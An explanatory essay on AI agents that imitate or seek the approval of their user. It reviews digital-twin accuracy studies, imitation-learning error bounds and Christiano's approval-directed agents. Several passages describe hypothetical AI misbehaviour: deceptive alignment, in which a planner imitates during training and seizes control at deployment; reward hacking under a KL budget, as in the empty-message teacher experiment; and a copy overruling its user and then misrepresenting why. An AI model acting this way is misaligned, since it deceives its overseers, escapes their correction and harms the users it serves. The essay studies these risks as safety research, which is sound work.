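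High accuracy and low correlation can occur together because many people give similar answers. Suppose four people answer 3, 4, 4 and 5 on the seven-point scale. A copy that predicts 4 for everyone is off by half a point on average, so its accuracy is 0.917, although its predictions don't distinguish between the four people. A second copy predicts 4, 5, 5 and 6. Its correlation is perfect because it puts everyone in the right order, but its accuracy is only 0.833 because every prediction is one point too high. One of the 19 studies, which measured how far people felt a lack of control, showed a similar pattern. Using all of a person's answers instead of demographics raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but raised accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

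Maya doesn't need her agent to rank her against her neighbours, but a correlation near zero means the agent has learned hardly anything that sets her apart from them and is accurate because it gives the popular answer. She would notice the problem only when she wanted something unpopular.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of score, because much the same copies can have a high accuracy ratio and a weak correlation. Twin-2K-500 had already applied Park and colleagues' test to copies built from its data, and reported 72% accuracy, or 88% of the participants' own consistency. Peng and colleagues then used the same people and the same 500 answers and found a correlation of 0.20.

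The two papers also calculated correlation differently. As Peng and colleagues point out, the first version of the interview study took one participant at a time and correlated the copy's answers with the participant's across questions. That test is easier because a copy that knew nothing about Maya could still guess that she cares more about her health than about golf, and guesses like that would correlate with most people's answers. The mega-study took one question at a time and correlated across people, so that kind of general knowledge helped very little.

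The questions also differed. The General Social Survey covers work, religion, family and politics, which people also talk about in a two-hour interview about their lives. The mega-study's questions were often about things that the 500 earlier answers didn't cover. To check how much those answers could reveal, Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model separately for each outcome, on up to 650 participants' real answers to the question it had to predict. The correlation between its predictions and the real answers stayed below 0.29. The copies did about as well as this model did when trained on roughly 180 people, which is impressive because the copies had seen nobody's answers to the question. The comparison also suggests that the copies mainly lacked relevant information about the person.

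These differences explain most of the conflict but probably not all of it, because the two teams also used different language models. Which study is the better guide for a personal agent depends on the task. Renewing Maya's insurance for the eleventh time is close to something she has done before, while an unfamiliar request from a stranger is more like what the mega-study tested.

### Five distortions

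Peng and colleagues also found five patterns in the errors. This analysis was exploratory, so the patterns are less certain than the headline figures.

The copies were too similar to each other. Their answers varied less than the real people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a copy's answer was closer to that of a model with no personal information (0.175 away on a scale from 0 to 1) than to that of the person it was meant to imitate (0.252 away).

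The copies also stereotyped people. A copy given all 500 of a person's answers was even closer, at 0.132, to a copy given only that person's demographics. If Maya is a retired teacher who rides motorcycles, a copy that stereotypes her answers mainly as a retired teacher would.

The copies were more accurate for participants with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. The paper calls this uneven accuracy representation bias.

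The fourth distortion is ideological. The copies were more willing than their originals to say that people can be trusted and to pay taxes for better healthcare for everyone. They were also more accepting of algorithms in hiring and saw targeted advertising as less of a privacy intrusion. This would bias an opinion survey, and it could lead a personal agent to accept tracking that the person would have refused, or to let software screen a job application. Each departure is small, but the bias comes from the underlying model, so a million agents built on it would all depart in the same direction.

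The last distortion is hyper-rationality, meaning that the copies knew more and reasoned better than people do. On questions with a correct answer, they tended to be right where people were wrong. People also tend to stay with a preselected option. The copies did not show this habit in a newly designed experiment, but they showed it strongly in a classic version, probably because the published result was in the model's training data.

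An agent with this fault would not reliably copy Maya's renewals. It might compare the quotes and switch her to Policy B, which saves £210 and looks like good service, but nobody designed the copy to work out what is good for her. If she renews out of loyalty, the copy has overruled her, and if she asks why, it may tell her that she would have done the same. The copy may also know things that Maya doesn't, so an agent that uses it to judge whether she needs a warning may wrongly conclude that she already knows Policy A excludes floods.

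### Newer models

Better language models have not fixed this so far. Peng and colleagues repeated their test with several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none beat GPT-4.1, whose best correlation was 0.232, at a setting that makes its answers less random. In the interview study, switching to Claude Opus 5.5 barely changed the accuracy of interview copies from two years earlier, though the questions were slightly different.

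Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested six other language models on the Twin-2K-500 data, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4. Accuracy was 68% to 72%. Correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and no better than chance for about half of the tasks. Correlations across questions for one person were much higher. The same split separates the two larger studies.

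The copies in this study were also too rational. One task tests whether people refuse a vaccine because they would rather risk harm from doing nothing than from acting. About 45% of people typically refuse, but the copies' refusal rate ranged from 0.2% to 9.4% across five of the models. A copy with access to the calendar of someone who would refuse might book the appointment anyway. Newer models were not consistently better. Of 16 known human biases, DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11, but Gemma 4, also a recent model, reproduced only 5.

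More personal data reduces some of the distortions. In the revised interview study, Park and colleagues used eight statistical measures of distortion and found that combining interview and survey data removed about half of the typical distortion. These copies agreed with their own person 73% of the time and with a generic copy 64% of the time, which reverses the mega-study's finding. They also had almost no partisan lean. But they remained just as hyper-rational in the economic games. Fine-tuning a model on the participants' answers didn't fix this and made the copies too generous. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews capture how people see themselves better than how they behave when money or reputation is at stake, and that records of actual behaviour might help. A personal agent with access to its principal's accounts would have such records.

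Findings from the Pew Research Center, which runs large US opinion polls, are less encouraging. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports that surveys of digital twins estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) adds that the twins exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look almost universal.

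### AI doubles that already speak for people

Even so, people use AI copies of themselves to talk to others. The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) describes several. Jeremy Allaire, who runs the stablecoin company Circle, trained an agent on his interviews, public writing and internal messages. His more than 1,000 employees can consult it before they bring something to him. Lenny Rachitsky, who hosts a podcast on product management, refers people who want advice to Lennybot, which has about 100 conversations a day. He made it with Delphi, a start-up that turns a person's material into a voice and text chatbot, and he now advises Delphi.

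Allaire was impressed by how well the agent captures his thinking. His impression is weak evidence of its accuracy, for the same reason that a spouse's confidence is. He could test the agent as Maya could test hers, by answering some of the questions himself and comparing answers. The stakes are fairly low because the employees can still go to him. Some people insist on talking to the real person. When Lou Shipley, who teaches at Harvard Business School, offered students meetings with his double, they wanted to meet him instead.

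A double in a job interview can do more damage. *Your next job candidate might send an AI twin* (Stoller, 2026) describes TwinCafe, a platform launched by Ashutosh Garg, head of the recruitment software company Eightfold AI. Job seekers upload a résumé, a LinkedIn profile and samples of their work, and recruiters can question the resulting twin before they meet the candidate. Garg hopes the twin will explain things like career breaks, and expects recruiters to send their own agents to question it. If the documents don't say why a candidate took two years off, the twin has to decline to answer or guess from other people's careers. A recruiter may take the guess as the candidate's own account, and a candidate who never sees the conversation can't correct it.

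## Agents that copy their user

The digital-twin studies found that current copies of people are not very faithful. The argument for copying a user anyway is based on safety and applies to copies good enough to pass for the person.

Paul Christiano's essay *Against mimicry*, on Arbital, describes a "copycat" agent that predicts its user's next action and then takes that action itself. Such an agent never does anything its user wouldn't do. If the user wouldn't try to take over the world, a good copy won't either, and the designers don't have to think of every possible takeover scheme in advance to rule it out. Christiano considers this way of preventing disasters exceptionally simple and robust, though the essay ends by rejecting the idea of building agents that copy their users.

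A proposal that an agent do what Maya would do in the same situation must define "the same situation", since Maya has hands and a voice and her agent has neither. Christiano suggests imagining Maya operating the agent by remote control. She still acts in her own interest, but she can send only the commands that the agent could send. This also gives a copy a reason to accept correction. If Maya tells it to stop a payment, it does what she would do if she were at the controls and received that message from herself, which is presumably to stop the payment.

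### Cohen and Hutter's argument

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply the same idea to human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let everyone die if they did. A copy that took control and then allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of anybody, and easy to distinguish from a real person. An advanced imitator, which by definition imitates well, would very likely not do either of these things. Cohen and Hutter limit this argument to systems trained purely to imitate. They think agents trained to plan over the long term could well cause extinction, and they want regulators to treat the two kinds of system separately.

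The first premise is weaker than it looks, because nobody has ever had the opportunity, and people who gained absolute power over a country have often used it badly. The second premise is stronger, since even a tyrant wants people to rule. The argument is therefore fairly strong against extinction but weaker against lesser abuses of power. It also doesn't rule out that Maya's agent will spend her savings as foolishly as a person might.

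Cohen and Hutter go on to answer six arguments that an advanced imitator would be dangerous after all. One comes from the machine-learning researcher David Krueger. In their wording, it runs roughly as follows:

1. "Achieve X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would".
2. At some point, an imitator will therefore find that "achieving X optimally" is the simplest description of some of the human actions in its data.
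3. In similar situations, it will then pursue X optimally and not as a human would.
4. The optimal way to achieve X usually involves taking control of humanity, so that all resources can go towards X.

Cohen and Hutter reject the second and third steps. People can be very thorough, as when engineers make ever smaller chips, but no engineer has taken over the world first to make success more certain. The data therefore contradict the claim that people act optimally in the sense the fourth step requires. The third step also fails because a predictor has to explain its whole dataset, and "these people act like people, except in contexts A, B and C, where they act optimally" is a more complicated explanation than "these people act like people".

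This reply seems right for a fully trained imitator in familiar situations. It is less convincing for a half-trained one, because a neural network may learn a rough rule such as "pursue the goal" before it learns how lazily and cautiously people pursue goals. The digital twins already make a mild version of Krueger's error when they correctly answer questions the person would have got wrong. For a personal agent, this mild version is a more realistic worry than a takeover. The reply also depends on having data that distinguish the two explanations, and no such data exist for situations that have never occurred. This matters a great deal once a designer tunes the copy for reward.

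Another argument, called deceptive alignment, is adapted from one by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. During training, an algorithm adjusts a network's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the recorded human action more probable. Deployment is the period of use after training.

1. One network that predicts well simply simulates the human.
2. Another contains a planner with a goal of its own. The planner believes that it runs on a computer on Earth, that its outputs during training change its parameters, and that its outputs during deployment affect the world.
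3. During training, this planner lets accurate imitations through, so that its parameters stay as they are.
4. During deployment, it takes control in order to pursue its goal.
5. Both networks fit the training data equally well, so training might produce the second.

Cohen and Hutter make two replies. The first is that a planner can arise inside the network only if it helps with prediction, and each prediction ends when the network produces its output. The planner therefore doesn't need to model a world that persists afterwards, let alone a future deployment. Their other reply is that the second network must still contain a part that works out what the human would do. During training, the planner would only ever approve that part's output. A fixed "yes" would work just as well, so training should gradually remove the planner and use its parameters for something more helpful.

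The reply about wear is the better of the two, though Cohen and Hutter say it isn't conclusive, and it is weaker if the planner and the predictor share parameters. The reply about beliefs is less convincing for a language model, which has read a great deal about how companies train and deploy language models and wouldn't have to invent the idea. Cohen and Hutter could answer that knowing about the world is different from modelling one's own effects on it, a distinction they use against another of the six arguments. Together the replies make a deceptive copy seem unlikely, but they don't provide a way to check for one, because the two networks behave identically in training. They also cover only pure imitators, whereas Hubinger and colleagues' examples concern reinforcement learning, which companies also use on the models behind personal agents.

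### Small errors over a long task

All of this assumes the agent is a good copy of its user. The simplest way to make such a copy is behavioural cloning. A designer records the situations a person met and what the person did in each, trains a model to predict the action from the situation, and lets the model act on its predictions. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) notes that training a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) is a special case of behavioural cloning.

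The weakness is that the recording covers only situations the person got into. Suppose Maya's agent handles a claim for a burst pipe, which takes 100 emails and form entries. At step 12 it enters the wrong date, and the insurer asks why the plumber's invoice is earlier than the leak. Maya never made that mistake, so the recording doesn't show how she would fix it. The agent has to guess, and a bad guess leads to a situation even less like those in the recording.

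Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved how bad this can get. If a copy departs from the person's choice with probability ε per step, and a task has T steps, then

extra cost of using the copy ≤ T² × ε

For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the limit is 100² × 0.001 = 10. If each error affected only the step on which it occurred, the limit would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. T is squared because the first error might happen at any of T steps and may spoil up to T steps.

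The bound holds only if the cost of each step lies between 0 and 1, so the most anyone could lose here is 100. The error rate ε must also be an average over the situations that the person meets, which a designer can measure from recordings. The bound is a worst case, but *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points out that the loss does grow with the square of T in some problems, and cites one where a model predicts a sequence from its own previous outputs. For the numbers above, the formula for that case gives about 4.7 expected mistakes. This is less than 10 because an error halfway through a task can only cause mistakes in the second half.

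The limit on the extra cost is lower when the person could easily recover from the copy's mistakes. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the person takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is then at most u × T × ε, if ε is measured on the situations the copy itself reaches. If Maya could settle the muddle over the date with a phone call, at a cost of 2, the limit falls to 0.2.

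Ross and colleagues propose a method called DAgger for getting a low error rate in those situations. The copy acts, the person says what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the designer adds those answers to the training data and retrains the copy. DAgger did better than earlier methods in tests on a racing game and *Super Mario Bros.* With a personal agent, the designer would show Maya the insurer's query and ask how she would reply.

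However, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid the T² growth in error in the worst case, even if it can question the expert as it learns.

### Later results on compounding error

The further assumptions are fairly natural. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) re-examines plain behavioural cloning, with no questions to the expert, but changes how training scores an error. The classic analysis assigns a loss of 1 to any wrong prediction. The logarithmic loss, the usual choice for language models, is ln(1/p), where p is the probability the copy gave to what the person actually did. If the copy gave that action a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.7; if it gave a probability of 0.001, the loss is 6.9.

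The number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to T rather than T² if the agent is trained with this loss and the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. If the total reward for a task also stays the same however many steps it has, the number needed doesn't depend on the task's length. Foster and colleagues confirmed this in a simulated walking task and an Atari game, where longer episodes did not make the copies worse. Length also made little difference in a simplified language task, though the results were less clear-cut.

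Their analysis assumes, among other things, that the copy uses one rule throughout the task, as most neural networks do, rather than learning a separate rule for each step. It also assumes that the set of rules training can choose from contains the expert's actual rule, a condition called realizability. The expert doesn't have to be good at the task. But if the expert is inconsistent, the square can return, and judging by her records, Maya is inconsistent, since she renews nine times in ten.

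Realizability, the assumption that some setting of the model matches the person exactly, is the assumption most likely to fail for a copy of a person. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen then, using a model with one adjustable number. In 99% of 100-step sequences, the person chooses each step as if by tossing a coin, and in the other 1% they make the same choice at every step. Setting the number to zero copies the common sequences perfectly and gets only the rare ones wrong. But the logarithmic loss adds up over all 100 steps of a rare sequence, so training picks a setting that fits the rare sequences better and the common ones worse. In general, the error can exceed that of the best available copy by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of steps, even with unlimited data.

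Jiang and colleagues found an efficient algorithm that reduces the factor to about √T. For T = 100, ignoring constants, the factor falls from roughly 100 to roughly 10. They also proved, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no efficient method of the same kind can do better in general. The theorems cover a simple class of models with two possible tokens, and it is not yet known whether large language models behave like this on real correspondence.

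Copying physical movement is harder than copying text or clicks. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a simple copy's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task when actions are continuous quantities, such as the force on a robot's joint. In their test system, doing nothing eventually beat every learned copy. Planning several movements at once and using more varied demonstration data both help. A personal agent that sends messages and payments mostly avoids this problem.

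Language models have their own version of compounding error, which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls self-conditioning. A model makes more mistakes when its earlier ones are in the conversation. Telling it to check its work did not fully fix this. Showing it only the most recent turns helped considerably, but that doesn't work for tasks that depend on what happened long before, such as an insurance claim. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the same study found that the effect does not shrink in larger models but disappears when the model reasons before each answer.

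So T²ε is better read as a warning about unfamiliar situations than as a forecast. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, observe that copying from recordings alone has succeeded, so it can't be true in general that a copy has to practise in the world. For Maya's agent, the practical question is whether it notices when her records don't cover a situation.

### When the copy cannot do what the person does

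Christiano's objection to copying does not depend on the task being long. In his example, a person is training a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about 3 seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does.

The person sometimes fails to stack the blocks but never stacks them slowly, so the robot that copies the person most closely is one that fails every time. Anyone would want the robot to stack the blocks slowly instead.

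The calculation uses the KL divergence, which also appeared in Marklund and colleagues' bound. For two policies P and Q,

KL(P ‖ Q) = the sum, over all actions, of P(action) × ln( P(action) / Q(action) )

KL(P ‖ Q) is zero if the two policies are the same. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. It can be read as the average evidence an observer gains in favour of P over Q by watching P act. The order of P and Q matters. If P sometimes does something that Q never does, KL(P ‖ Q) is infinite, because a single such action proves that Q isn't responsible. If only Q takes actions that the other policy never takes, the divergence can stay small.

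Now let P be the robot and Q the person. The person never stacks slowly, so a robot that ever does has an infinite divergence. A robot that always fails has a divergence of 1 × ln(1 / 0.05), or 3.0 nats, because the person fails 5% of the time. Always failing is also the policy most likely to match the person on a given trial, with a 5% chance compared with 0% for always stacking slowly.

The example still holds if the person occasionally stacks slowly, say once in a thousand trials. The closest copy then divides its trials between the two things it can do, stacking slowly and failing, in the same ratio as the person, 0.001 to 0.05, so it still fails 98% of the time.

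Something similar could happen to Maya. Suppose she usually phones her insurer and talks the premium down, but occasionally gives up and pays the full price. An agent that can't make phone calls could write a polite letter instead. But if she has never written one, an agent that copies her as closely as it can will give up and pay the full price every year.

A robot that always fails doesn't behave like its user, as copying promised, even if a defender of copying can answer that giving up is harmless and that critics really want an agent that is both safe and more useful. Christiano says that what happens depends on how the system approximates an objective it can't meet. The obvious fix is to score the robot on how well it does what the person was trying to do. That means either inferring the goal or asking somebody to rate the attempts, and neither is plain imitation. This problem, unlike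 most failures in this field, should shrink as agents become more capable, because there will be fewer things that a person can do and the agent can't.

### Tuning a copy for reward

Few companies deploy a pure copy. A language model starts out by imitating human text, and its developer then uses reinforcement learning to make it more useful. To keep it from drifting too far in pursuit of a flawed reward, the developer may charge it for departing from the original. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual objective, which is to maximise

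reward − β × KL(agent ‖ copy)

where β sets the price of departing. This looks like an attractive compromise. The reward makes the agent better than its user, and the penalty keeps it recognisably like its user.

The penalty helps in practice, though developers don't always use it. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that, with an ordinary learned reward, models trained with the penalty did much better than models trained without it. According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), several recent large training runs worked well with no penalty. In the experiments of *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the penalty did worse than a different method, which steers training towards regions where the reward is more accurate.

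The penalty is also easier to evade than it seems, because one unlikely action can make later ones likely. Suppose the copy gives an action a probability of 0.001, and the agent takes it with certainty. The penalty is ln(1 / 0.001), or 6.9 nats. Ten unrelated actions of this kind would add up to 69 nats. But if the agent opens a letter to the insurer with a threat, which Maya would do once in a thousand letters, the copy will predict the same tone for the rest of the letter, so continuing in that tone adds almost nothing to the penalty. Over a correspondence of a thousand steps, the single penalty of 6.9 nats averages 0.007 per step.

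Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, turn this into a theorem about ideal predictors. Their predictor considers every explanation of the data that a computer program could express, and halves an explanation's starting weight for each extra bit of program that it needs. This is a formal version of Occam's razor. The proof goes roughly like this:

1. Pick any explanation that fits everything the trusted person has done so far.
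2. Pick a simple event that has never happened, such as Maya's bank balance passing £100,000.
3. Write a second explanation, which agrees with the first until the event occurs and afterwards takes whatever actions score highly on the agent's reward.
4. The event hasn't happened yet, so both explanations have made identical predictions and the data can't favour either.
5. The second program is longer only by the code for the event, the reward, the search for high-scoring actions and one further number. If that comes to 20 bits (an unrealistically small figure, chosen for the arithmetic), the second explanation keeps about a millionth of the weight of the first.
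6. When the event occurs, the honest predictor therefore gives the high-scoring behaviour a probability of at least about one in a million. The tuned agent can switch to it for about 14 nats and then keep it up for the rest of its life.

This can happen however decent the trusted person was. Maya might never do what the agent does after her balance passes £100,000, but the predictor has no data on how she acts in that position, so it can't rule out that she would.

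More data hardly helps either. With more data, more of the simplest events have already occurred, so the next new one takes slightly more code to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this code grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

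This is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's reply to Krueger, that the data rule out superhuman planning, because the probability involved is very small. (Hutter is an author of both papers.) A plain copy acts on a one-in-a-million possibility only about once in a million chances, whereas an agent tuned for reward searches for such possibilities. The safety of a copy therefore doesn't carry over to an agent that merely stays near the copy.

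Part of the trouble is the direction of the KL divergence. Training makes KL(person ‖ copy) small, and the penalty keeps KL(agent ‖ copy) small. The designer wants KL(agent ‖ person) to be small, but the other two don't guarantee that. Suppose Maya never does a certain thing, and both the copy and the agent do it with probability 0.001. Then KL(person ‖ copy) is about 0.001 and KL(agent ‖ copy) is zero, but KL(agent ‖ person) is infinite. Limiting total variation, another common measure of distance, would be worse. Cohen and colleagues show that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the flawed reward, even if the copy is perfect.

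The theorem is about a predictor that no computer can run. It is alarming only if near-maximal reward is dangerous and the agent is clever enough to find strategies that achieve it. Cohen and colleagues argue that such reward is dangerous when an agent can seize control of its own reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) reaches a related conclusion without ideal predictors. If very large errors in the reward are not rare enough (the errors are heavy-tailed), some policies get an enormous score and achieve nothing of value with almost no KL divergence. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, the penalty can work. The size of the reward's worst errors therefore matters, and it is hard for a designer to find out beforehand.

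### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also tried this on a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. The agent played a teacher in a chat, and untuned Mixtral wrote the student's replies. A separate small model scored how positive each reply's sentiment was, from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. Untuned Mixtral was also the copy they tied the agent to.

The researchers set a fixed limit of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole 256-token conversation. They didn't use a weighted penalty because they couldn't find a weight that worked. The agent either ignored the penalty once it found a good trick or never learned anything. They trained three agents with the 20-nat limit and four with the 10-nat limit, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

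With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages. When the teacher's message was empty, the student's reply was too, and the sentiment model gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used much of its budget establishing this pattern in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral assigned a high probability to further empty messages, so each one used almost none of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. A budget of 10 nats was too small to do all of this, but the agent used most of it trying and had moderate success.

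GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Better teacher | More complex or unpredictable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untuned model against 20-nat agent | untuned, 88.7% | untuned, 96.0% |
| Untuned model against 10-nat agent | untuned, 84.7% | untuned, 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

The teacher behaved worse when it had more freedom to pursue the reward. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering a student with silence in even one of every 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent was more than 10 nats from the people whom the copy imitates, even though it was within 10 nats of the copy.

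When conversations were longer but the budget stayed the same, empty messages were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. A developer who tracks the average divergence per token would see it fall as conversations got longer, and might be wrongly reassured.

This is one small experiment with a model that is now old, and a teacher staying silent is not a catastrophe. The result supports the theory's claim that an agent can switch to simple behaviour with little penalty. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test whether the highest-scoring strategies are themselves simple.

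### A copy that asks when it is unsure

Their remedy keeps the penalty but changes the copy from an ordinary predictor to a pessimistic one. An ordinary predictor averages over credible explanations, so an action keeps some probability if any of them gives it some. A pessimistic predictor gives each action the lowest probability that any credible explanation gives it.

Suppose three explanations of Maya's record remain credible. Under these explanations, the chance that she renews her policy is 0.9, 0.8 or 0.6, and the chance that she switches is 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4 respectively. The pessimistic copy takes the lowest probability for each action, so it renews with probability 0.6, switches with probability 0.1, and asks her with the remaining probability of 0.3. When her balance first passes £100,000 and the explanations disagree widely, it will mostly ask.

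If the true description of Maya is among the credible explanations, the pessimistic copy never gives an action more probability than she does. An agent that stays within 10 nats of the copy is therefore also within 10 nats of Maya. Any chance of the agent doing something she would certainly never do would put it infinitely far from her, so the limit rules that out. Cohen and colleagues sum up the change of principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

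Nobody knows how to build this copy at scale. The exact version requires an impossible amount of computation. A group of separately trained models could replace the set of explanations, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because all the models might omit the same possibility.

The agent also needs someone to ask. If the explanations disagree completely, it may refuse to act, which would not help Maya on the night her cover lapses. Its questions do become rarer. Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda proved in earlier work that the cubes of the probabilities of asking at each step have a finite sum, even over infinitely many steps. This rules out an agent that keeps asking one time in ten. It would allow a probability of one divided by the square root of the number of steps. Maya would then have answered about 200 questions by the 10,000th step,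 and the agent would be asking at about one step in every hundred.

### The user's own mistakes and skill

Even a perfect copy of Maya would keep renewing Policy A, and that would not count as an error under the guarantees in this field, because they all compare the copy with the person. For example, Ross and Bagnell's bound limits only how much worse than Maya her agent can be.

Copying can also multiply a mistake. Suppose Maya answers 100 messages a month and falls for a fraudulent one about once every ten months, or once per 1,000 messages. An exact copy that handles 5,000 messages a month for her would fall for five a month. Maya might become more careful after the first, but a copy trained on last year's records won't unless somebody retrains it.

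The limit on skill is more serious for a designer who wants the agent to do things its user can't. Christiano notes that robots already make movements a person could hardly produce by remote control, so there is nothing for the robot to copy. The designer could have the agent copy a person who has AI help, or could tune the copy for reward and accept a larger KL budget. Cohen and colleagues expect that an agent held near a pessimistic copy could be somewhat better than a human, but they say they have no route to the best possible performance.

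The designer can't tell from the budget what the agent will use it for. If a copy of Maya would choose Policy C with probability 0.001, an agent that always chose it would use 6.9 nats of the budget. Always leaving the cellar off the application form would use the same amount if she would do that one time in a thousand.

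## Agents that do what their user would approve of

A copy of Maya can't do anything she wouldn't do, and tuning the copy for reward weakens the safety argument for copying. Christiano's alternative relies on her judgment instead of her behaviour. People can often recognise a good action they would never have thought of. Maya might not think of offering to fit a leak alarm in return for a lower premium, but she would approve of an agent making that offer.

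### Arthur and Hugh

In *Approval directed agents*, which Christiano wrote in 2014, Arthur chooses each action by predicting how his overseer, Hugh, would rate it:

Arthur's action = the action a with the highest E[ R(a) ]

R(a) is the rating, from 0 to 1, that Hugh would give to action a after considering it at length. E is the expected value, used because Arthur can't be sure what the rating would be. For an agent that understands ordinary language, Christiano phrases R(a) as the question of how good Hugh would say the action is if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide.

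Hugh rarely answers this question himself. Arthur predicts the answer, so Hugh can oversee many agents at once, and the imagined Hugh can spend hours on a choice that Arthur has to make in a second. Christiano prefers a few hours of reflection to a few centuries because very long reflection might change what Hugh cares about and would be harder to predict.

Arthur acts only on what looks good to both of them, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of his decisions. If Hugh is a poor chess player, Arthur will play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even if he can see better ones. Christiano suggests a partial way round this. Hugh could rate the small steps in Arthur's reasoning, such as which line of play to examine next, and Arthur might then play much better than Hugh. (Another way is to give Hugh AI help.)

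Hugh's job is easier than it may sound because he judges an action only on the information Arthur has. If one of two boxes contains a diamond, Hugh needs to judge only which box is more likely to contain it, given Arthur's evidence. The designer of an agent with a fixed goal would have to judge whole futures, which takes far more wisdom.

### The bridge that might collapse

The proposal also depends on how Hugh uses the scale. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. He thinks there is a 1% chance that it will collapse, and he believes that Hugh knows whether it will. Suppose Hugh always gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0. Driving is the best action unless the bridge collapses, so its expected rating is 0.99, compared with 0.01 for waiting. Arthur therefore drives, even though he thinks he has a 1% chance of being killed.

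One remedy is for the ratings to reflect how bad each outcome is. Hugh could give 1 for a safe crossing, 0.995 for waiting and 0 for driving onto a bridge that collapses. Driving still has an expected rating of 0.99, but waiting now has 0.995, so Arthur waits. The other remedy is for Hugh to judge the decision only on what Arthur knew. Arthur then gets a low rating for gambling, even if the bridge holds. Christiano recommends using both.

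Maya's insurance has the same structure. If the yearly flood risk is 1%, Policy B turns out best in 99 years out of 100. If she waits until the end of each year and gives a thumbs-up only when the agent bought the policy that turned out best, an agent trying to earn her thumbs-up will buy Policy B every time. Ratings in pounds would correct this, because they would reflect the full cost of a flood, and the agent would buy Policy C. Simple approval buttons are therefore a poor way to teach an agent about rare disasters.

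Christiano also advises Hugh to sometimes make Arthur consult the real Hugh when the stakes are high, even if Arthur already knows the answer. Arthur may be just as confident when wrong about Hugh as when right, so a rule of asking only when unsure would miss the worst cases.

### Why a careless Hugh gets a lacklustre Arthur

Christiano's main safety argument is that approval-direction fails gracefully. An agent with a slightly wrong goal would pursue that goal hard and have a reason to hide this from anyone who might correct it. Arthur has no such reason. If Hugh is apathetic and rates everything after a quick look, Arthur does the mediocre work that Hugh would accept, and Hugh soon notices and starts rating more carefully. If Arthur turns out to be cleverer than anyone expected, some of his cleverness is wasted, because he can't use plans that Hugh wouldn't rate highly.

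Arthur is also easy to correct. If Hugh tells him to shut down and would rate obedience highest, he shuts down, even if he believes that he would be more useful running. The same openness lets Hugh replace a bad design, or even appoint a new overseer. (It is a weakness too, since anyone who talks Hugh into appointing them gains control of Arthur.)

The argument depends on two conditions. The first is that Arthur has no goals of his own. He might need to plan in order to predict Hugh well, and the part of him that plans could have a goal. Christiano answers that Hugh's approval could also govern the steps of Arthur's reasoning, but he treats this as probably the most important open question. The second condition is that Hugh can see the poor work. Christiano expects Hugh to notice the mistake quickly unless Hugh approves of actions that conceal it. That exception is large, because people do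 reward some kinds of concealment, as the research on flattery described below shows.

### The crater and Yudkowsky's objection

Christiano later extended the argument to all act-based agents, which serve a user's short-term preferences about what to do next. Such an agent needs only a vague understanding of people to know that its user wouldn't kill themselves, approve of being killed or prefer to be killed. Christiano argues that a very wide range of behaviours around the right one is "good enough". An agent anywhere in that range will ask the user what to do and won't manipulate them, so the user can steer it towards the right behaviour. However, such agents have only as much foresight as their user.

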